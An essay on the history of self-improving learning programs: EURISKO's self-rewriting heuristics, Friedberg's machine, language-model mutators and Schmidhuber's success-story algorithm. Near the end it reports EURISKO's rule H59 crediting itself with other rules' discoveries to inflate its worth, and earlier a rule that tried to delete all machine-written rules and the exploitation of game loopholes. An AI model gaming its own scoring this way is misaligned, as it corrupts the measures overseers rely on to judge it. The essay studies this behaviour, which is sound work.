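A single failure can't show which of these rules is right. The first forbids a particular substitution, the second forbids changes to a particular slot, and the third forbids any change of connective. All three forbid the change that failed, but also many others that might have worked. EURISKO therefore gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded in detail how they performed. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second permanently.

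These are rules about how to rewrite rules, and EURISKO learned them from its own failed rewrite. However, they only exclude bad candidates. This can raise the proportion of good candidates, but the program still needs another way to generate them. Lenat does not report how many bad rewrites the surviving rules prevented, or whether they also blocked any good ones.

### Results in mathematics

Lenat first gave EURISKO the set theory concepts that AM had started with. By then he, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had improved AM's heuristics by condensing most of the 243 into 50 more general ones. EURISKO repeated many of AM's discoveries, and its knowledge came to include number theory. Lenat tidied up some of what it found there, for instance by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one.

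EURISKO started with about 200 mathematical concepts and evaluated another 1,000 in about 500 hours of running. It rated 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These concepts included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot, 4 of which applied only to heuristics.

One of the 11 heuristics is that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO had found that multiplying numbers was quick, while finding all the ways to factor a number was slow. The time it lost on factoring was large even compared with the time needed to look for a better method. A person might well draw the same lesson from the same experience, and Lenat thought EURISKO would have run better if it had started with this heuristic.

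But EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that generations of mathematicians had left little for simple methods to find, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

The process was also slow. Lenat estimates that EURISKO spent about a quarter of its time in mathematics trying to produce new heuristics and slots. If that share holds for all 500 hours, it spent about 125 hours on them, or roughly seven hours for each of the 18 useful ones.

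### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a version of Traveller in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. A ship has about 50 design parameters, many with about 10 possible values, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships. If there were 50 parameters with 10 values each, a single ship would have 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Battles involve little tactical skill, so the better fleet normally wins.

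Lenat added three heuristics for running simulated battles and 146 units describing the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. This fleet was close to the one that the game's designers had found to be best using a mathematical model.

After each simulated battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would favour the winning design. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between them. At first it changed its designs at random. It soon found that fleets with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour did better, and used rules like these to choose later changes.

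EURISKO improved both the ship designs, which were solutions to the problem, and the rules for choosing changes to them, which acted as learning rules. One of its more general rules was that the best choice is usually almost, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and its typical ship had agility 2, just above the minimum.

EURISKO made some discoveries by accident. In one battle, an otherwise terrible fleet avoided defeat because the enemy could not hit its tiny, very agile lifeboat. EURISKO made a rule of including such a ship, and then designed an odd-looking ship to destroy enemy lifeboats. It also found loopholes. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, enough to run the ship.

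In July 1981 the fleet won the national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. In a typical battle, the fleet lost about 15 of its 96 ships in the first exchange and sank about 5 of its opponent's 20. After two exchanges it had 70 ships left to its opponent's 11, and after four it had 46 left to 1. Most opponents resigned early. The runner-up entered a similar but less extreme fleet.

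The organisers changed the rules and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Many of EURISKO's designs became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. For instance, it used the nearly-extreme rule to find a ship with great firepower and practically no defence. EURISKO won again with a fast, unarmoured fleet, whereas most of its old fleet had been slow and heavily armoured. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped competing.

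The second win is better evidence of learning than the first because EURISKO had also kept heuristics for finding good fleets, and these still worked after the game's rules changed. A program that had only found one good fleet would have had to start again. But Lenat did not compare EURISKO with a copy that lacked the 1981 heuristics, so nobody can tell how much time they saved. He also did not compare it with a simpler search run for the same number of hours.

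### Lenat's share in the work

EURISKO used 1,300 hours of processor time on the fleet. Lenat reviewed the results after roughly every 12 hours of machine time, or about 100 times in all, deleting heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

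This division is a judgement, not a measurement. Lenat credits the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest, and he sometimes spotted mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of EURISKO's time. For example, Lenat reports that the program found the idea of fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier ship, but underestimated how powerful it was.

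Lenat was therefore part of the scoring. EURISKO could measure whether a fleet won, and most of its ship designs had to pass that test. The value of a heuristic was harder to measure, since a bad one might waste days before this was visible in the records. Someone who understood the rules could save a lot of computing by spending a morning reading them. As a result, the heuristics in the final system were those that passed both the program's tests and Lenat's judgment.

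### Circuits and simulated evolution

Lenat considered chip design the other field in which EURISKO had made valuable discoveries. The task was to find new devices for three-dimensional circuits. EURISKO generated a device, determined what it did, and checked whether that function was useful. It began at the level of electric charges moving through different materials, and quickly reinvented known components such as the MOSFET, a common type of transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised the project, thought this level was too low, so the researchers moved the program to a higher one.

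In chip design, EURISKO found a small symmetrical device that computes two logical functions at once, and Lenat's group made it the basic building block of their designs. EURISKO also learned layout heuristics, such as running the wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as long as the search for fleets.

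EURISKO made one of its discoveries in this field through a mistake. It had split up a test whose first part checked that a position was inside the grid, so cells on the right-hand edge counted those on the left-hand edge as neighbours. The result was a remarkably small memory cell that would work only on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist.

EURISKO also worked on a simulation of evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. It found that animals that had improved after losing some of their ability to fight had also become more sensitive to nearby predators. It then wrote a rule that made mutations in these two traits more likely to occur together. With rules like this, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears.

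Lenat says that evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly when the heuristics guided them. This comparison is the closest he comes to a controlled test of EURISKO's learning rules. It supports the claim that the program could learn to search better, although he gives no figures in this paper. The heuristics improved the search for animals, but he does not claim that they also improved the search for heuristics.

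### Changing its own program

EURISKO also worked on its own code. Lenat gave it units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own functions. It worked out from examples that the Lisp function EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. EQ is a fast test of whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. A heuristic suggested making EQUAL try EQ first. To Lenat's surprise, this made it faster, which revealed a flaw in that version of Lisp.

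EURISKO then went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ and EQ with EQUAL. Most of these changes were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were genuine self-improvements. These mainly made the program faster.

Bugs followed every change to EURISKO's control code, the part that chooses topics, tasks and rules. Lenat blamed these bugs on a poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Even so, storing the control code as units let EURISKO explain what it was doing and notice when a step was taking suspiciously long and might never finish.

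Russell Greiner, a member of Lenat's group, wrote in an unpublished draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), that essentially everything in EURISKO was explicit and easy to modify, but that the user was still making almost all the significant changes. He expected the program to take over making them in the near future. The draft contains a long conversation in which EURISKO helps an engineer set up a chip-design system and then improves it, but Greiner labels the conversation imaginary.

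### How much of this was recursive?

EURISKO had the structure of recursive self-improvement. Its heuristics could change any heuristic, and the changed versions took part in later changes, as the rules from the H12 episode did.

Lenat gives an even more direct example, in which a rule rewrote itself. The rule looks for a unit in which a usually dull slot is more interesting than a usually interesting one, then creates a variant of the unit with the dull slot's content in the interesting slot. In mathematics, it can suggest studying things that are not examples of a concept. The rule was slow and tended to trigger a lot of further work. When EURISKO applied the rule to the rule itself, it found that having enough time, usually a minor condition, was unusually important here. It created a version that first checked for plenty of processor time. The new version proved more useful, its worth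 rose, and EURISKO eventually retired the original.

This change makes the improver better at its job, but it is modest because it only stops the rule from running at bad moments. One such change doesn't show that the next will be easier to find.

Lenat reports that between the start of work on EURISKO and 1982, people wrote 25 heuristics about heuristics by hand and the program produced more than 300. These counts are not much help either, because he does not say how many of the 300 were any good, how many repeated what existing rules did, or how many survived his reviews.

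The recursion would be effective only if later rounds produced better heuristics than earlier ones for the same effort. Lenat could have compared the number of useful heuristics from the first 250 hours of mathematics with the number from the second 250, but he gives only the total. He could also have removed the heuristics that EURISKO had written about heuristics, restarted the program and seen whether it did worse. Without such a test, the successes in Traveller and chip design show that EURISKO could learn useful rules, but not that it became better at learning them.

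Full access also made the program fragile. Lenat had to add a small amount of protected code after one rule raised its own worth by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Another rule was to delete all machine-written rules because they were terrible. The machine had written that rule too, and luckily it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Critics, successors and the recovered code

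In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's written account of AM did not make clear which techniques had produced the program's results, and did not always match what the program did. They did not deny that the results were impressive, but other researchers could not build on AM if they could not tell which parts of it mattered.

This criticism also applies to EURISKO. When a program has hundreds of heuristics, some may have been written, knowingly or not, to lead it to a particular discovery. Lenat had tried to rule this out in AM. He says he wrote down all but a few of its heuristics before he started programming, and excluded any that would be useful in only one situation. But readers had to take his word for it, because a heuristic that looks general in English may be much more specific in code.

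Lenat and Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They again traced AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered, and they defended the improvisation in many parts of the work as a possible strength. A later blog post, *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings that arose because Lenat had described AM in informal pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation. That may clear Lenat of misleading anyone, but it supports the complaint that readers could not reconstruct the program from his account.

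Few people tried to build another EURISKO. In the 1980s, Kenneth Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a reimplementation called Cyrano, which had a cleaner design and required new concepts to be consistent with existing ones. *lets reimplement eurisko*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, mentions that Haase claimed to have improved on EURISKO and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also debated runaway self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson, disputed this. One participant was baffled that such a successful program had had almost no follow-up.

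For decades, other researchers could not check Lenat's account against his code. LessWrong's wiki says that nobody knew what had happened to EURISKO's source code until it turned up in the Stanford AI Laboratory's archives after Lenat's death in August 2023. Stanford's library also holds *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), a printout of AM's program. Researchers can now compare Lenat's descriptions of AM's heuristics with the code itself, as they would need to do to address Ritchie and Hanna's criticism.

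The Traveller results are harder to check. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the web page that announced the find, has a question mark after "Traveller" in its title. Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not include the version that won. A saved copy from 1981 would show who wrote the surviving rules, because each unit records the person or heuristic that created it. But determining how much Lenat's reviews contributed would also require the rules he deleted, or running the search again without him.

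## Why most changes to a rule make it worse

The hit rate is the share of proposed rewrites that turn out to be useful. Any program that improves by proposing and testing changes depends on it, because the program spends computing time on failed proposals as well as good ones. The hit rate depends on how the program chooses its changes and on how good its rules already are, since a good rule leaves fewer changes that could help. EURISKO's history suggests that it depends just as much on the language in which the program writes its rules.

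### Worse than chance

In 1958, Friedberg proposed a way for a computer to learn a task without being given a precise method. The computer would try many programs and, for each position in the program, favour the instruction that had most often accompanied a success. The Harvard Crimson reported that he tested the idea on an IBM 704 by simulating an imaginary computer, Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman's programs had 64 instructions. One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 only if both bits are 1) and put the answer in a particular place.

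The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it could fail several hundred thousand times before its first success. Marvin Minsky pointed out in 1961 that it took about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance.

A learner can do worse than chance if its trials are too similar. Herman's learner changed one instruction at a time, so each program shared 63 of its 64 instructions with the one before. If an early instruction sends the program into an endless loop, changes to later instructions make no difference, and the learner may test hundreds of programs that all fail for the same reason, whereas completely new random programs would fail for different reasons. A small change to a program usually has either no effect or a large one, which Minsky called the mesa phenomenon. The space of possible programs is therefore mostly flat regions, or mesas, with few slopes for a learner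 to climb.

Minsky also blamed the way Friedberg's machine assigned credit, because it rewarded each instruction separately. An instruction that fetches a bit is useful only if another instruction then uses that bit, so credit should go to groups of instructions that work together.

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the learner and compared it with versions that did not grade individual instructions. They concluded that grading can help. Minsky disagreed because the modified machine was still a little worse than chance, and he thought the modifications had helped only by making its steps larger and more random. Both observations could be correct, since grading may improve a poor search and still leave it slower than guessing. Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty worked better. Minsky accepted this as a real success but noted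 that grading had played no part in it.

### Why mutation suited mathematics

AM, Lenat's mathematics program, also changed code without regard to its meaning, yet in its early stages more than half of its new concepts were good. Lenat traced this success to Lisp. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp function that tests for examples of it. The function for "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept.

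This worked because John McCarthy had designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so common mathematical ideas have short definitions in it. Short definitions are much easier to find by accident. With 20 symbols, there are 8,000 possible strings of three symbols but about 10 trillion strings of ten. Most strings of either length are nonsense, but a program can find a useful one among 8,000 by chance. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp functions, and that its success now looked "much more like a fluke".

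AM also declined partly because its definitions got longer. As it built new concepts out of old ones, they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change stopped producing sensible results. Lenat first blamed the decline on a lack of heuristics for the new fields. By 1983 he regarded new heuristics as only one of four possible remedies, and thought a better vocabulary or a human collaborator would have been more powerful.

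### Why the same mutations ruined heuristics

In 1976, Lenat took the obvious first step of letting heuristics change one another, as they had changed mathematical concepts. But each heuristic's condition and action were still large blocks of Lisp, many more than a page long. Most of the altered heuristics were useless, and often harmful.

A small change to code can have unexpected effects. Suppose a function checks that x is a number AND that x is greater than zero. Removing the first check should make the function more general, but the program may then try to compare a word with zero and stop with an error. EURISKO hit such errors when it removed conditions from Lisp functions. It then added a heuristic that "AND" sometimes means "do in sequence", and that removing a condition is likely to work only when the order of the conditions doesn't matter.

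A program that rewrites its heuristics succeeds less often than one that invents concepts. As Lenat explained in 1982, relying on a bad heuristic for a while also does much more damage than keeping a concept that leads nowhere.

### Shorter pieces and a growing vocabulary

Lenat solved this by dividing heuristics into slots, which he chose by looking for code that many rules shared. Many rules printed a message near the end, for example, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing there. The slot handled the shared details, so each entry could be shorter. After many such changes, no large blocks remained, and the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old methods of changing and combining code then began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics.

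The slots also gave some indication of what each piece was for. An entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, was always a series of instructions for creating units, usually by copying and modifying an existing unit. Creating each unit normally took about ten seconds. A change that kept to this pattern would probably still create units. The program had no such pattern to follow in a page of undivided Lisp.

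Lenat suggested in his 1982 paper that heuristics get their power from a kind of continuity in the world, meaning that if an action works in one situation, similar actions will probably work in similar ones. A program that edits text can benefit from this only if similar texts produce similar behaviour. Similar texts usually behaved differently in Friedberg's machine code, but Lenat's slots made similar behaviour more likely.

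No fixed set of slots was enough, however, because new kinds of rule contain code that fits none of the existing slots. The pieces then grow long again and the hit rate falls. On average, EURISKO defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat came to think that maintaining a suitable representation was even more necessary than discovering heuristics, because good heuristics might not make up for a badly matched representation. Adding a slot changes which rewrites are easy to make next, even though it solves no problem by itself, so the set of slots is effectively part of a self-rewriting program's learning rule.

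Lenat and Brown concluded in 1984 that AM and EURISKO worked by manipulating the form of expressions, and that this produced discoveries only where form was closely related to content. They therefore considered representation crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies. On their account, Lisp's designers deserve some of the credit for AM's mathematics.

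Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, added that if a program is to run for many rounds, form and meaning must stay closely coupled as it adds its own concepts, and it must be able to use each new concept in later discoveries. A good starting language therefore helps only as long as the program's additions to it are also good.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it properly. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded and then failed. The drop from 60 lines to 3 is also weak evidence, because it took place over six years in which Lenat changed other parts of the program too. He could have tested the explanation by writing one set of heuristics in both forms, applying the same random changes to each, and counting the useful results.

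### The price of a low hit rate

The hit rate of one in 500 in EURISKO's circuit work can serve for a simple calculation. Suppose each candidate has this chance of being an interesting device, independently of the others. If the hit rate is h, the average number of trials for each success is 1/h, which here is 500. The chance of at least one success in n trials is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

After 500 trials, the program still has a 37% chance of having found nothing. It needs 1,497 trials for a 95% chance of finding at least one device. The table compares other hit rates, assuming each trial takes a minute.

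| Hit rate | Average trials per success | Trials for a 95% chance of success | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | 1,497 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 14,978 | about 3½ days |

Lenat thought that one interesting candidate in 500 was a suitable level of difficulty. If one in five were interesting, nobody would need an AI program to find them. One in a billion would have been out of reach in the 1980s, since a billion trials at a minute each would take about 1,900 years.

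An improvement takes far more trials when it requires two changes at once. If each change has a one-in-500 chance and neither helps without the other, the program needs an average of 500 × 500 = 250,000 trials. If it can recognise the first change as progress and keep it, it needs only about 1,000. This may be why dividing problems into parts helped Friedberg's machine.

A better learning rule can also raise the hit rate. If a new heuristic excludes 400 of the 499 bad candidates and keeps the good one, the hit rate rises from one in 500 to one in 100, and the next discovery takes a fifth as many trials. EURISKO had rules of this kind, which excluded certain changes of AND to OR.

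### Language models as proposers

A language model trained on large amounts of code has learned which pieces of code tend to go together, so when asked to change a program, it usually writes the sort of edit a programmer might make. It can alter a function and all the lines that depend on it in one proposal, whereas a random mutator would have to make several matching changes by luck.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on code changes made by programmers and used it in place of random mutation in a program that evolves other programs. In one test, they put one to five bugs into a short program that works out whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd, and measured how often a single mutation repaired it. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs and reached zero at five. With the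 language model, it fell only at the fifth bug.

One would expect the exponential fall if a mutation has to get several independent changes right at once. The language model largely avoided this fall, but the exercise is common and its training data probably included correct versions. The paper's main experiment was a harder test, in which the system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build simulated walking robots, a kind of program absent from the original model's training data.

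Later systems have needed fewer proposals. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the earlier FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The difference reflects more than the hit rate, because AlphaEvolve also gives its model more information and can spend hours evaluating a candidate. Still, spending hours on each candidate is practical only if the search needs relatively few of them.

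A language model's edit can look plausible without improving the learning rule. The model learns what programmers tend to write, which is only indirect evidence of what makes a learning rule better, and the evidence is weaker for rules unlike any in its training data. Its mistakes may also be harder to detect, because a bad edit may run normally and look sensible, while random mutants often crash. Some of the model's edits do crash, which is why the coding agent that Ren and colleagues built needed automatic checks.

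How much a higher hit rate helps depends on the test that scores the changes. Suppose the test accepts every useful change and 1% of the others. If one in 500 proposed changes is useful, the test accepts about five bad changes for every good one. If one in five is useful, 96% of the accepted changes are good. But if the bad changes also become so plausible that the test accepts 20% of them, only 56% of the accepted changes are good.

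## Keeping the changes that earn more reward

A test of a rewrite is most useful when it gives a result soon after the change. This is often possible for a task rule. For example, a program with a better rule for choosing chess moves soon starts to win more games. But a learning rule helps only when the program uses it to find better task rules, and by then the program may have changed in many other ways.

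### Why the credit comes late

Suppose a chess program starts spending more time studying each lost game. At first it plays fewer games and wins no more often, so the change looks like a mistake. A few hundred games later, the extra study leads to a much better rule for endgames. By then the program has also changed its opening moves and faces different opponents, so a rise in its winning rate could come from the longer study, the new openings or weaker opponents.

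An experimenter could separate these causes by running two copies of the program from the same starting point. A program that has to learn while it works usually can't do this, because it can restore its old rules but not the old state of the world. It therefore has only one example of what happened after each change.

EURISKO had trouble assigning credit even to things simpler than learning rules. Energy guns had lost their value in Traveller mainly because of enemy armour, but Lenat reports that the program concluded instead that a weapon which can't hit anything at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat still thought this was a good lesson. With learning rules, the chain from cause to result is longer, so such a mistake can happen at more points.

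### Evolving the programs that do the evolving

Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis applied genetic programming, a form of simulated evolution, to this problem. A computer starts with a population of programs, runs each one and scores the results. It then breeds new programs from the better ones, either by copying them with random changes or by swapping pieces between two of them. This breeding procedure is the learning rule, and a programmer normally writes it.

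The thesis also applied evolution to the breeding procedure itself. One way is to keep a second population of breeding programs and score each by the quality of the programs it produces. A third population can then breed those breeding programs. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, calls this meta-evolution and says that the thesis went on to a meta-meta-level and beyond.

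Schmidhuber (2017) describes the thesis as the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. Whether it was first depends on how one counts Lenat's EURISKO, which helped inspire the thesis and had heuristics that rewrote heuristics several years earlier. In a later paper, Schmidhuber and two co-authors distinguish his work from Lenat's partly on the grounds that EURISKO occasionally needed a person to define which concepts were interesting.

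*Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* contains a second design, a small programming language that could refer to and extend itself. Schmidhuber put it under pressure to organise itself but found no concrete cases of self-reference. He thought his computers were clearly too weak to produce any in a reasonable time.

Other researchers later tested a form of the first idea in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, which evolves the breeding operations alongside the programs they breed. The test problem was to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The method works only if the language for writing the operations preserves variety among the programs. A breeding operation that always returns a copy of the best program so far would score well, since its offspring are as good as anything in the population, but it would never produce anything new. The score for a learning rule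 therefore has to reflect what the rule makes possible later, which the quality of its first products may not show.

### Reward per unit of time

Separate levels of evolution also multiply the number of trials. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, dropped the levels. His program has a single life, without resets, and chooses each instruction using a single set of stored probabilities. Some instructions change these probabilities, including those of the instructions that make the changes. Learning is therefore one of the program's ordinary actions and takes time as the others do.

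The scorer assigns each change a value equal to the average reward per unit of time since the program made it. That time includes the time the program spends learning and evaluating itself. The reward includes whatever the program earned after later changes, so an early change gets credit for later ones that it helped bring about.

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, turned this into a general procedure that can supervise almost any learning method. It uses a stack, a list in which the program adds and removes entries only at the top. The stack holds old parts of the program's policy, separated by checkpoints. Each checkpoint records a time and the total reward up to that time. The success-story algorithm then works as follows:

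1. Before the program changes any part of its policy, it puts a copy of that part on the stack.
2. At an evaluation, the algorithm calculates the reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint. It compares this with the rate since the checkpoint below, or since the start of the program's life if there is none below.
3. If the rate since the newest checkpoint is higher, the changes stay. The algorithm adds a checkpoint for the current time, and the program carries on.
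4. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the saved copies above the newest checkpoint to restore the policy as it was then. It removes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the next one.

If no checkpoints remain, the algorithm adds one for the current time and the program carries on.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. After each evaluation,

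R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The program must have earned reward faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it.

For example, suppose the program has earned a total reward of 100 by time 1,000. It changed its policy at time 600, when its total was 40, and again at time 900, when its total was 88. There is a checkpoint at each of these times.

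| Measured since | Reward earned | Time taken | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| The change at 600 | 60 | 400 | 0.15 |
| The change at 900 | 12 | 100 | 0.12 |

The algorithm first compares the reward rate since the change at time 900, which is 0.12, with the rate since the change at time 600, which is 0.15. It undoes the later change because 0.12 is lower. It then compares 0.15 with the program's lifetime average of 0.10 and keeps the earlier change. The later change would have survived a comparison with the lifetime average, even though the reward rate had fallen from 0.16 between times 600 and 900 to 0.12 afterward.

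Undoing the change does not recover the 100 units of time the program spent on it. That time now counts against the change at 600, whose rate has fallen from 0.16 to 0.15. An early change therefore gains or loses credit depending on whether the program's later changes are good or bad, so the criterion can favour a better learning rule without a separate test for learning rules.

### When to evaluate

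Whether the algorithm keeps a change can depend on when it makes the comparison. Suppose a program earns a reward of 0.10 per unit of time until time 1,000, when it sets its first checkpoint and adopts a more thorough learning rule. The extra work reduces its rate to 0.05. At time 1,200 the new learning rule finds a better task rule, and the rate rises to 0.20.

An evaluation just before this discovery would undo the new learning rule, because the program would have earned 10 units of reward in the 200 units of time since the checkpoint. That is a rate of 0.05, against a lifetime average of about 0.09. By time 1,600, it has earned 90 since the checkpoint, a rate of 0.15, against a lifetime average of about 0.12, so an evaluation then keeps both changes.

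Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good way to choose these times in advance, because nobody knows how long the reward will take to arrive. They therefore let the program learn when to request an evaluation. The program can then protect a slow change until it has had time to produce reward, but it can also protect a bad one. Delaying an evaluation has a downside, since the lost time counts at the next one. The program also can't avoid evaluation forever. In their implementation, no instruction's probability can fall below a small minimum, so the instruction that ends a series of changes and allows an evaluation will eventually come up.

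Late evaluation also makes it harder to tell which change increased the reward. In the example, both changes come after the same checkpoint, so the algorithm keeps both or undoes both. If the program would have found the better task rule anyway, the algorithm keeps the thorough learning rule even though it wasn't needed, and the program continues to waste time on it.

### Learning a series of mazes

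The first learning method that Schmidhuber and colleagues supervised in this way was based on Levin search, which looks for a program that solves a given problem. Levin search gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability, and doubles the total time whenever it finds no solution. Likely programs that run quickly therefore come first, and a program stuck in a loop can't stop the others from running.

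Levin search, used by itself, solved a maze with 952 open squares in which the agent could sense only whether the way was clear in front, to the left and to the right. It took about 97 million steps to find a four-instruction program that followed a shortest path of 127 steps. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation, failed to solve the maze within a billion steps with similarly limited information.

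To make the search learn from experience, the experimenters raised the probabilities of the instructions in every successful program. They tried this in a smaller maze with up to seven goals. The agent first had ten rounds to find four goals, each one further away than the last, followed by ten rounds with five goals, ten with six and ten with seven. The table shows the results when the agent kept its probabilities from one set of goals to the next.

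| Method | Steps to find all seven goals in the first round that included them | Steps in all 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search, fixed probabilities | 27,820,000 | not given |
| Adjusted probabilities | 289,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Adjusted probabilities, with the success-story algorithm | 230,000 | 873,000 |

Most of the improvement in the first round with seven goals came simply from adjusting the probabilities, but undoing some of the adjustments cut the total work by more than half. At the end, 996 changes were still in force without the algorithm, compared with 63 with it. The algorithm also made the learner less sensitive to the size of each adjustment. The learner solved every task in a reasonable time whatever size the experimenters chose, whereas only small adjustments worked for many of the goals without the algorithm.

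The agent's progress from the fifth goal to the sixth shows how undoing a change can help. The simplest program for reaching the fifth goal ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and turn right. Finding that program made this ending more probable, but the best program for the sixth goal needed a jump back to an earlier instruction in the same place. The agent searched for a long time without reward, so its reward rate fell and the algorithm undid some of the recent adjustments. Jumps became more likely again, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. Testing the adjustments on the fifth goal would not have revealed the problem, because they were right for that goal.

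When the experimenters reset the probabilities each time the set of goals changed, the agent took more steps over the whole experiment but ended each stage with faster solutions. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the slower solutions without resets to habits left over from earlier goals.

### A program that changes its own probabilities

In the maze experiments, a fixed procedure adjusted the probabilities. The program could not replace this procedure, so the learning rule stayed the same. In another experiment, the program made all the adjustments itself. It had seven kinds of instruction, including addition, subtraction, multiplication and one that raised the probability of a chosen instruction in a chosen place. It began by choosing among them at random.

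It had to compute five formulas of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and harder formulas became more common as its rate of reward improved. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the hardest formula almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

This comparison exaggerates what self-modification achieved. Random search would have had to find the hardest formula from scratch, while the program worked up to it through easier ones. Squaring x + y − z three times gives the eighth power, so each solution supplied most of the next one. A fairer comparison would give the same sequence of formulas to a program with a fixed learning rule, such as the one in the maze experiment.

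Some evidence suggests that the program changed how it learned. It soon made the probability-raising instruction much more frequent, then made it rare near the end, when there was little left to learn. It carried out about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. The program's changes controlled its later changes, so the process was recursive in structure, but it is uncertain whether the recursion was effective. The experimenters say it is difficult to tell how far the program was using self-modification to get better at self-modification, and that their graph gives only a vague idea.

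The same method also worked on tasks that change because other learners improve. In one experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other to reach a goal. At first they reached it about once in 300,000 cycles of operation. Over 130,000 trials, the average length of a trial fell by a factor of 60. In another, three agents chased one another, each earning a point for a catch and losing a point for being caught. All three kept finding changes that met the criterion, even as their opponents improved, because they lost points more and more slowly.

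### What survival does not guarantee

The success-story criterion describes what has happened so far. Changes that have been followed by faster reward are assumed to stay useful until their record gets worse. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that the program will find the best policy, or that it will earn more reward each hour than the last. They also can't say how quickly it will improve, since this depends on the environment and the program's initial instructions.

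A program can also satisfy the criterion by never changing anything. If reward keeps falling whatever the program does, this is the only outcome the criterion allows, because it will undo every change. In the example with the change at time 900, suppose the task became harder at that moment and the old policy would have earned only 0.08. The new policy was then a real improvement at 0.12, and the algorithm was wrong to undo it. If the task had become easier, a useless change would have survived. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it never observes what the old policy would have earned. (Schmidhuber later designed a machine that must prove a change useful before making it.)

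Even so, the criterion is considerably better than EURISKO's records of worth, at least for judging learning rules. No one has to read the rules each morning, and the criterion counts the time each change takes against it. It also relies on a reward that the program can't simply assign itself.

### A rule that claimed credit

In EURISKO, a rule called H59 listed itself as a discoverer of good conjectures that other rules had found, which raised its worth to 999 out of a possible 1,000.

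H59 could do this without understanding scores. EURISKO gave higher worth to rules credited with good discoveries and, other things being equal, gave priority to running rules with higher worth. A rule that happened to add its name to other rules' discoveries would therefore run more often and have more chances to add it, so the process meant to spread useful rules would spread this one too.

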